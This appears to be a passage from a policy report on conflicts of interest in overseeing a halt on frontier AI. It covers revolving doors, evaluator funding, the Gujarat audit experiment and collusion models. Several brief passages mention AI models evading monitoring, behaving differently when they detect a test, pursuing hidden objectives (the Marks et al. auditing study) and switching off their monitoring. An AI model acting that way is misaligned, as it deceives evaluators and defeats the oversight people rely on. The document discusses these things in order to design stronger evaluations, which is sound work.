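One study found no systematic difference in results between lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. But Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva found that past jobs did affect SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements, according to McCombs School of Business. Teams flagged errors 32 per cent of the time if no member had worked for the company's auditor, but only 16 to 19 per cent if one had. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the companies, but it was widest in the reviewers' first three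 to five years at the SEC and then began to narrow, as one would expect if loyalty to a former employer caused it. The study of lawyers could have missed such an effect because it compared their results across all cases, not just those involving their old firms.

### Which of these a halt resembles

The patent and SEC results probably differ because the employers wanted different things. A patent law firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the agency builds a strong case, and a lawyer can demonstrate that knowledge by winning cases for the agency. SEC cases also take place in public against opposing lawyers, whereas supervisors at the patent office tend to approve junior examiners' decisions with little scrutiny. The two studies don't contradict each other, since an official could be tough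 in general and lenient towards one firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues that whether the revolving door is desirable varies from agency to agency.

A decision to lift a halt looks more like a decision at the patent office. The likely future employers are the few developers, who all gain from the same decision. Staff would write much of the case in private. Ending a halt would also set off a wave of hiring, so staff who recommended it could help create the jobs they hoped for.

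The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill are closer to the SEC's cases. If charters are hard to get, developers will pay well for people who know how to get them. That gives staff a career reason to write demanding rules, and perhaps needlessly complicated ones. Staff have no similar reason to be strict about ending the pause, because developers won't need experts in ending it once it is over.

These studies cover fairly junior people. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the evidence on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and think researchers have neglected the risk posed by its senior officials. A senior official can choose who drafts a recommendation and keep sending it back until the drafters change it.

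### David Sacks's investments and waivers

The best-known current example in AI is David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work a year. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office published a letter asking whether he had exceeded the limit. According to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a hostile watchdog, he co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation and faster permits for data centres. He was also the architect of Trump's order against state AI laws.

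Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency, at least $85 million of it his own, Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio). The White House gave him waivers that let him work on policy anyway. The cryptocurrency waiver covered "any conflict of interest" in matters that affected the digital asset industry generally, according to *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* (The Lever). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a sham and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

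Sacks replied that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at substantial cost to himself. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a White House memo that put his remaining private investments in cryptocurrency companies at under 3.8 per cent of his investment assets.

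The waivers reflect the administration's view that the public gains from employing an industry insider. That argument is reasonable in the case of AI, where few career officials have financed or built a technology company. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, defended Sacks as necessary for competing with America's rivals. Toynbee makes a more modest case for SEC accountants from industry, arguing that they have practical knowledge and can concentrate on the riskiest areas.

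Sacks's defence is strongest on xAI, because a halt would most directly affect a stake in a developer. The figure of 400 investments also overstates the problem, since many of those firms probably use AI without training frontier models. Craft has invested in Replit, for example, whose AI coding tools could still run on existing models during a short halt. But the investments Sacks gave up do not show how much he would gain from those he kept, and 3.8 per cent of a billionaire's wealth could still be tens of millions of dollars. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring because Trump had fired its director a month before the cryptocurrency waiver.

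Sacks still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said fears about AI were becoming "a panic". Hashim's *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (2026) reports that Sacks has opposed a government-coordinated slowdown, warning that it would lead to regulatory capture. It also reports that two executives at Craft, his venture capital firm, are directors of Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group that employs a lobbyist and gives the same warning. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may join boards in a personal capacity.

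People with no investments in AI share Sacks's opinions, so a rule about who may draft the case for lifting a halt should be based on investments rather than opinions, as with panel members. The rule should also require complete information about past clients. Johnson, Roberts and Shaw (2026), in *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties*, published the financial disclosures of more than 1,500 Trump appointees and found at least a dozen who had declined to identify former clients. Nobody can check whether an official is loyal to an unnamed client, so a person who can't disclose past clients should not work on the decision.

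### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's preferred term for AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no statutory authority, no budget of its own and no formal place in government, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It therefore could not lift a halt that Congress had enacted, but it could write the recommendation that a president uses to press a regulator or to justify signing a repeal.

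Its four leaders have different backgrounds. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, previously chaired the SEC, according to *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (Combs, 2026). He spent most of his earlier career at Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was a senior executive at Uber. He sold xAI shares for between $5 million and $25 million in January 2026, after the company made a deal with the Pentagon, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*.

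The fourth, Andrew Ferguson, made his career mainly in government law and now chairs the Federal Trade Commission. He is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting but agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. If those advisers are the council that Sacks co-chairs, most of the people responsible for the report will have money in AI. However, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not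 tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to take responsibility, so they have not simply repeated the industry's views.

### Moves between government AI institutes and developers

Government institutes that test AI models have exchanged people with developers from the start. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and Jade Leung joined it from OpenAI. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the equivalent US institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on the companies'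 behalf.

None of this shows that anyone softened a test. Irving and Christiano were known for their research on AI safety, and an institute without people like them would have struggled to test frontier models. There seems to be no study of AI institutes like the one on patent examiners, partly because the institutes are new and small. An institute could make such a study possible by recording who worked on each test and where they worked next.

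Staff can also face pressure from their own government. The US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November 2026 (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*). A cooling-off period would not protect testers from pressure by a White House that wanted development to resume.

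### Cooling-off periods and bans on named matters

Cooling-off periods temporarily bar people who move between government and industry from certain work. For at least a year after leaving, senior US officials may not contact their old agency on behalf of a client. US law also permanently forbids former officials to represent a company before the government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. This permanent ban applies to matters that involve specific parties, so it would cover one company's charter but probably not a decision to lift a halt on the whole industry.

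The one-year rule restricts former officials' contact with their agency but not where they work. When the SEC's enforcement chief, Robert Khuzami, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the agency for the firm's clients but could still advise them behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. Less senior staff have more freedom. Over five years, former SEC personnel filed 789 notices that they intended to represent companies before the agency, some within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*.

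A halt statute could close the first gap by naming the decision to lift as a matter that the permanent ban covers. It could close the second by forbidding anyone who drafted the recommendation to take pay from a developer for a year. Federal contracting law similarly bars an official with a leading role in awarding a contract worth more than $10 million from working for the winner for a year. The head of the department should wait two years, like panel members. Testers who had no part in the recommendation could leave for a developer at once, as long as they stayed away from their old cases.

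A year without work in one's own field is expensive, so the government should pay for it. If 15 drafters left, paying each of them $250,000 would cost $3.75 million.

Cooling-off periods can also apply when a person joins the government. The SEC seems to avoid the most obvious conflicts for only a year. Its accountants had a 3 per cent chance of reviewing a company that their former firm audited in their first year, and a 25 per cent chance in their second. The study's results suggest that three years or more would be safer. A new department could still hire people from developers straight away and not let them work on their former employer's charter. For the industry-wide decision, it could pair each of them with a co-author who has never worked for a developer.

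### Pay, careers and secondments

Paying officials more makes a future industry job less tempting. Patent examiners with two years' experience earned roughly 75,000 to 104,000 dollars in 2024, while a patent attorney could start at up to 160,000, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. The gap is far wider in AI, where leading researchers at developers can earn millions, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below 200,000 dollars. Congress has let the SEC and the banking regulators pay more than the ordinary scale, and could do the same for AI specialists. A hundred specialists at 600,000 dollars each would cost 60 million a year, slightly less than the hypothetical developer from the earlier example loses in a day. The political obstacle might be greater than the expense, because each specialist would earn more than the president.

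A career track for technical staff would help the government keep people it can't afford to pay as much as AI developers do. A good tester could then rise to a senior post without becoming a manager, and would have less reason to please a future employer. But someone who stays for ten years may lose touch with how companies build frontier AI. Regular periods at a university with enough computing power would reduce that problem, though few universities have it.

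Secondments, in which an employer lends a person for a limited time, bring in more recent knowledge. As with panel members, recusal works for decisions about the employer's own charter but not for decisions about an industry-wide halt, so an engineer on loan from a developer should explain technical evidence but not draft any of the recommendation. The engineer also should not see competitors' secrets, which rules out much of the useful work. Borrowing people from universities and non-profit laboratories is easier, and US law already provides for it.

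### When a ban leaves an agency short of staff

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for restricting the jobs officials can take later. A ban can put talented people off joining an agency, and the prospect of a better job may make those who do join work harder. Restrictions on hiring from industry can do just as much harm. Of the SEC accountants Kubic and his colleagues studied, 76 per cent had a connection to a Big Four firm, so a strict rule would have left the agency with few people to assign.

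Suppose a new department needs 60 specialists who stay for three years on average, so it must hire 20 a year. If 40 good candidates apply each year, it can choose the better half. If a five-year ban on working for any developer deters three-quarters of them, only 10 will apply, and hiring them all would sustain only 30 specialists. People with fewer outside options would probably stay longer, but they would have to stay for six years on average to fill all 60 posts. The department would probably also lose the strongest candidates, because those with the best outside offers would have the most to lose from the ban.

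Some opponents of AI development might support a long revolving-door ban because the resulting staff shortage would also prolong the Sanders-Casar pause. But the department's leaders, under pressure to end the pause, might fill the posts with people who can't tell a good safety test from a poor one and would have to ask the developers.

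## Who pays for research and safety evaluations

Even a department with excellent staff would rely on research and tests done by others. Developers pay for much of that work, and a few philanthropists and governments pay for most of the rest. Evaluators, the people or organisations that test AI systems and report the findings, have no vote on a halt, but an evaluator's report may determine a panel's decision if the panel has little other evidence.

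### How money can affect findings without anyone lying

Funders influence research first by choosing which questions to study. A developer that wants a halt lifted might pay for ten studies of how AI could help cancer research and none of whether its newest model can evade monitoring. Even if every study were honest, the panel deciding whether to lift the halt would learn far more about the benefits than about the risks.

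Companies can also influence what evaluators look for by proposing laws. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators working to that standard would have little reason to look for smaller harms. This matters less for a halt than for everyday AI products, because catastrophic risk is the main reason for a halt, but someone still has to decide what counts as "imminent".

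Access is another source of influence. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Developers can also have influence without making threats. If a developer gives early access to five research groups whose past work it liked, those groups will publish first, and a panel looking for experts will find them first.

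Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individual contracts that the public rarely sees. These contracts let a developer influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and how much of it is published. Medicine has the same problem, according to Devji and Busse (2017) in *Cochrane in CORR*, who report that agreements limiting academic authors' independence are common in industry-funded trials.

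In a well-known example from mathematics rather than safety, OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model that did unusually well on the test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, and the first version of the paper didn't disclose it.

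The hope of repeat business may be the strongest pressure on a professional evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns 5 million dollars a year from a developer, and expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a favourable report but only 60 per cent after a critical one. A critical report would then cost it 1.5 million dollars in expected revenue. It could avoid that loss without falsifying anything, by calling a result "inconclusive" instead of "worrying", or by accepting the developer's explanation of a strange result without running another test.

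### How large the effect is in medicine

Medical trial reports usually name their funders, so researchers can measure how results differ by funding source. The main evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

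Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to draw a conclusion.

Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies on most of the standard signs of bias. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the reviewers suggested that sponsors can influence a study through the framing of its question, its design, its analysis and "spin" in its conclusions. A drug company might, for example, compare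 its new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Similarly, an AI developer could test a model's safeguards only against attacks that it had already trained the model to resist.

Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, which would produce a gap even without bias. That probably explains some of the difference. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern among 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. This comparison has the same weakness, since outside funders may choose riskier questions.

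A panel should therefore discount industry-funded studies somewhat but not ignore them. The right discount for AI is unknown. Medicine has public trial registers and a regulator that reanalyses companies' data, and AI research has neither, so industry funding could skew its results more. But anyone with access to the model can repeat many AI experiments in days, whereas repeating a drug trial may take years.

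### Who funds AI expertise now

No complete public record shows who funds AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer-science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. It does not show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Developers also fund safety research directly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to set up an AI Safety Fund, which started with just over 10 million dollars for outside researchers.

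Think tanks often name their donors but seldom say what the money paid for. ITIF, which opposed the Sanders-Casar bill, lists large technology companies among its supporters. Staff should record this in the register of interests, though it does not refute ITIF's argument. The best-known allegation of pressure on a think tank concerns New America, which in 2017 parted with a team whose leader had praised a European fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. It denied that Google had anything to do with the decision.

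The evaluator METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic then joined with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture already had a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so a damaging report could also hurt Accenture's sales.

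*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators of this kind keep full editorial control, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the outcome. Given its partnership, Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition on commercial ties. Disputes over what evaluators could publish had already begun by mid-October.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that year, while RAND was helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

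A philanthropist with a firm view about catastrophic risk can influence which questions researchers ask, much as a company can. A researcher who concluded that the danger was small might struggle to get a second grant from that philanthropist. Cochrane has compared the findings of medical studies by funding source, but nobody appears to have compared company-funded and philanthropically funded studies of AI. A panel could make such a comparison possible by requiring every study it considers to list its funders, including those who gave computing time.

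### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a different way to pay evaluators comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

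*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to test a new audit system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool rather than from the plant. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate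 quarter 35,000.

The colleges also checked some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (the dust and soot in boiler smoke), most of them only just. The colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut that share by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent.

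Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain this result.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the effect of those readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong, gives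 a fall of 28 per cent in air and water pollution, but the original study found no clear effect on air.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. They also argued that the changes depended on one another. Without spot checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about 1,300 dollars per plant and produced benefits worth 7,300, though this left out some of the plants' costs of reducing pollution.

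Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. J-PAL does not report how accurate the audits have been since then. This gap matters because the researchers had warned that the people doing the spot checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What would carry over to AI

Separating an AI evaluator's pay from the developer would be fairly easy. A central fund could pay the evaluator a fixed fee regardless of the findings, and the fee would have to be high enough to cover thorough work.

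Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat because there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to join than the researchers needed. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. If only five organisations could evaluate a frontier model and two had recently worked for its developer, only three would be left to draw from, and the developer could try to win over all three with offers of other work. A halt statute should therefore stop evaluators from selling consulting or other services to the companies they evaluate.

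A strict rule against past ties would shrink the pool of evaluators further, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers a ban on everyone with a prior connection to a developer impractical. Rotating evaluators also has a drawback, because each new one must learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. For regular evaluations, a random assignment lasting three years would be a reasonable compromise. For the single decision to lift a halt, the fund could assign two evaluators to each model and have them work separately, so that the decision would depend less on which evaluators were drawn.

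Spot checks would be the hardest part to copy. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. But an AI model may show a dangerous capability only when given the right instructions and tools, and it may behave differently if it detects a test. Rerunning the first evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model would let a second evaluator expose invented or selectively reported results, but not a danger that neither had thought to test for. That risk is serious if evaluators come from the same circles and think alike, a concern Kalkar and colleagues also raise.

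Testing evaluators on models with planted flaws could partly solve this problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The only team without access to the model's inner workings and training data failed, which also shows how much access matters. A central fund could mix models with known flaws into evaluators' ordinary work and pay a bonus for accuracy. It would have to include sound models too, or evaluators could earn the bonus by reporting a flaw every time. An evaluator that was good at finding planted flaws could still miss others.

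The plants in Gujarat had a reason to respond because the regulator could punish them. An honest evaluation of a frontier model would achieve much less if a panel could lift the halt without explaining why it disregarded a bad result.

### Auditors under the White House accord and the draft bill

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are about to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee it all.

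On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The accord is voluntary and specifies no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

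Each company picks its own auditor, so the auditors' incentives resemble those in Gujarat before the reform. They are worse in one respect, since Gujarat's regulator could at least revoke an auditor's certificate. The auditors will report to the board committee, which may help directors find problems, but a body deciding on a halt has no right under the accord to see the reports. But the accord should bring outsiders into all six companies within weeks, which no law could have done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

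Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a stricter proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, an outside body that checks whether a developer is following its own safety rules and whether those rules are good enough. The AI testing centre at the Commerce Department would issue the licences and receive the audits, and it could revoke a licence for a serious failure of independence or for obsolete methods.

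Licensing would keep out the worst evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed one. The draft would also protect verification organisations from lawsuits over harm that a model caused after they had audited it, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave a careless evaluator with little to fear except losing its licence, so the centre would need enough staff to inspect the evaluators' work.

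From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit by someone "financially independent" of them, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. Read literally, that might rule out an auditor who depends on the developer's fees for income. A law California passed in September lets organisations seek official designation as verifiers, but developers do not have to use them.

Ball proposes letting developers choose among several licensed private bodies that compete to certify them. Developers would join voluntarily in return for protection from some lawsuits. Competition could produce better methods and would give a developer an alternative to an incompetent evaluator. It could also reward leniency, so Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. If evaluators were assigned at random instead, a developer could object to one that lacked the right skills or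 had a conflict of interest, as long as someone else ruled on the objection.

### Developer fees, levies and public money

The table below compares four sources of money. Random assignment is a way to choose evaluators, not to pay them, and it could work with either a levy or a public budget.

| Who pays | Who usually picks the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
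| The developer under evaluation | The developer | Quick, and needs no new law | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| All developers, through a levy | The body that runs the fund | No evaluator depends on one developer | The industry may bargain over the fee |
| Taxpayers | A government agency | No money comes from the industry | Politicians can cut the budget |
| Philanthropists | The evaluator or the donor | Independent of developers' fees | The donor's views may affect the questions |

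Credit ratings illustrate the risk of having AI developers pay for their own safety evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

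A levy would deal with this problem most directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that all developers pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they complete agreed stages of work. The administrator would operate under the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governance, and would keep a reserve for repeating tests. Several people behind the proposal work for AI evaluation organisations that might receive money from the fund. The Gujarat results are a better reason to support a levy, because they came from an experiment.

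The American precedents offer only limited support for an industry levy. Listed companies pay a compulsory fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's inspections of auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and every five years the industry negotiates the terms with the agency, including target dates for decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before these deadlines later had more safety problems, although the FDA disputed their analysis. A halt statute should set the levy by formula and keep developers from attaching deadlines to it.

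The cost would be small compared with the stakes. If a thorough evaluation cost $20 million and six developers each needed one, the fund would have to raise $120 million. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections would lose $20 million in about seven hours of a halt.

An evaluator paid only when a developer applies to release a model would earn nothing during a halt and so would have a financial reason to want development to resume, while one whose only contract was to monitor the halt would have a reason to want it to continue. The fund could avoid both problems by paying evaluators a fixed yearly amount for several years, whether or not the halt continued.

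Public money avoids dependence on developers, but it brings political risk. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise 100 million dollars a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and verification organisations. Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending bills, so a company unhappy with the centre's findings could lobby for cuts. A president who wants the halt to end could also put pressure on a public evaluator, so its place within the government matters.

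A mixture of public and industry money may work best for research, as opposed to evaluations of particular models. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors. An AI institute on this model could pay academics to study questions that developers would rather not fund, such as how often safety tests miss a dangerous capability.

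Evaluators need the right to publish, whoever pays them. They should file a plan before testing and later report every test they ran, so that nobody can quietly drop the bad results. The developer could have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but someone else should rule on those requests. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, because otherwise a developer could improve its chances of a favorable result by withholding information.

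If a government imposed a halt before it had a levy or fund to pay for evaluations, it could borrow a method from Britain's financial regulator, which can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. The developer would still pay, but it would no longer choose the evaluator. The evaluator would have to please the regulator to get more work, which is also a problem if the regulator wants a particular answer. The regulator should therefore choose the evaluator at random from a list published before the halt began.

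## Keeping evaluators, promoters and decision-makers apart

A regulator that picks its evaluators at random may still want a particular result, especially if the result would affect its other work. Governments often combine jobs that matter to a halt: promoting the AI industry, testing its systems, and deciding whether it may resume development. A promoter might help companies export their models or speed up permits for data centres. Capture is easier if that promoter also runs the tests or makes the decision.

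### How one job interferes with another

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, assess whether the stations were safe, and decide whether to license them. By the early 1970s, critics and some of the commission's own researchers believed it was playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote nuclear power.

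Combining promotion and safety testing in one office is a problem partly because success in promotion is easier to see. A director can show a minister ten new data centres, but can't show the accident that a cautious test prevented. The office also settles conflicts between the two jobs in private. If the head of testing wants another month and the head of exports has promised a launch in May, their director can choose May. Two separate bodies would have to argue by letter, and a court or journalist could ask for the letters.

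Having the same agency test AI systems and decide whether to approve them causes problems even if the agency has no role in promoting the technology. An agency that has already made up its mind may order only the tests that support its view. Once it has approved a system, it has a reason not to look for evidence that it was wrong. For this reason, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has been outside the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can blame the department's aviation regulator for a crash without criticising an organisation it belongs to.

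### What an honest report has to be worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses an employer who relies on a supervisor to watch a worker. In a halt on frontier AI, the employer would be the panel deciding whether to lift it, the supervisor would be the evaluator, and the worker would be the developer. When the evaluator finds a problem, the developer gains if the evaluator reports finding nothing, and can share that gain with the evaluator. To prevent such a deal, the panel must make an honest report worth at least as much to the evaluator as the developer can offer for a false one.

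A later version, which Tirole developed with Jean-Jacques Laffont, allows for favours losing some of their value in transfer. Suppose hiding the result is worth *S* to the developer, and the evaluator values favours at a fraction *k* of what the developer spends on them. The extra reward for honesty, *w*, must then be at least *k* × *S*.

The hypothetical developer loses 2 billion dollars a month, so an unfavourable report that prolonged the halt by six months would cost it 12 billion (*S*). Even if only a thousandth of any favour reached the evaluator (*k*), honesty would have to be worth 12 million dollars more to the evaluator than lying. Few governments would pay a bonus that large, though the evaluator's fear of losing its licence or reputation counts towards the sum. Reducing *k* and *S* is cheaper. Bans on consulting and cooling-off periods reduce *k* by making favours harder to deliver,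 and *S* falls if the decision to lift the halt doesn't depend on any single report.

A large reward for bad news would also tempt an evaluator to invent some. Tirole avoided this problem by assuming that the evidence is "hard", meaning that the supervisor can hide it but can't forge it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed in a related model that the possibility of collusion costs the employer nothing extra when the supervisor's report is hard. Tirole concluded in 1986 that the employer can't use the reports at all if nobody can verify anything in them.

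Evidence about frontier AI lies somewhere between hard evidence, which others can verify, and soft evidence. A saved record of a model switching off its monitoring is fairly hard if another laboratory can rerun the test. An evaluator's impression that a model "seems deceptive" is soft. A developer that refused to let anyone keep a copy of the tested model would therefore keep the evidence soft, whatever its stated reason, so a halt statute should require a sealed copy.

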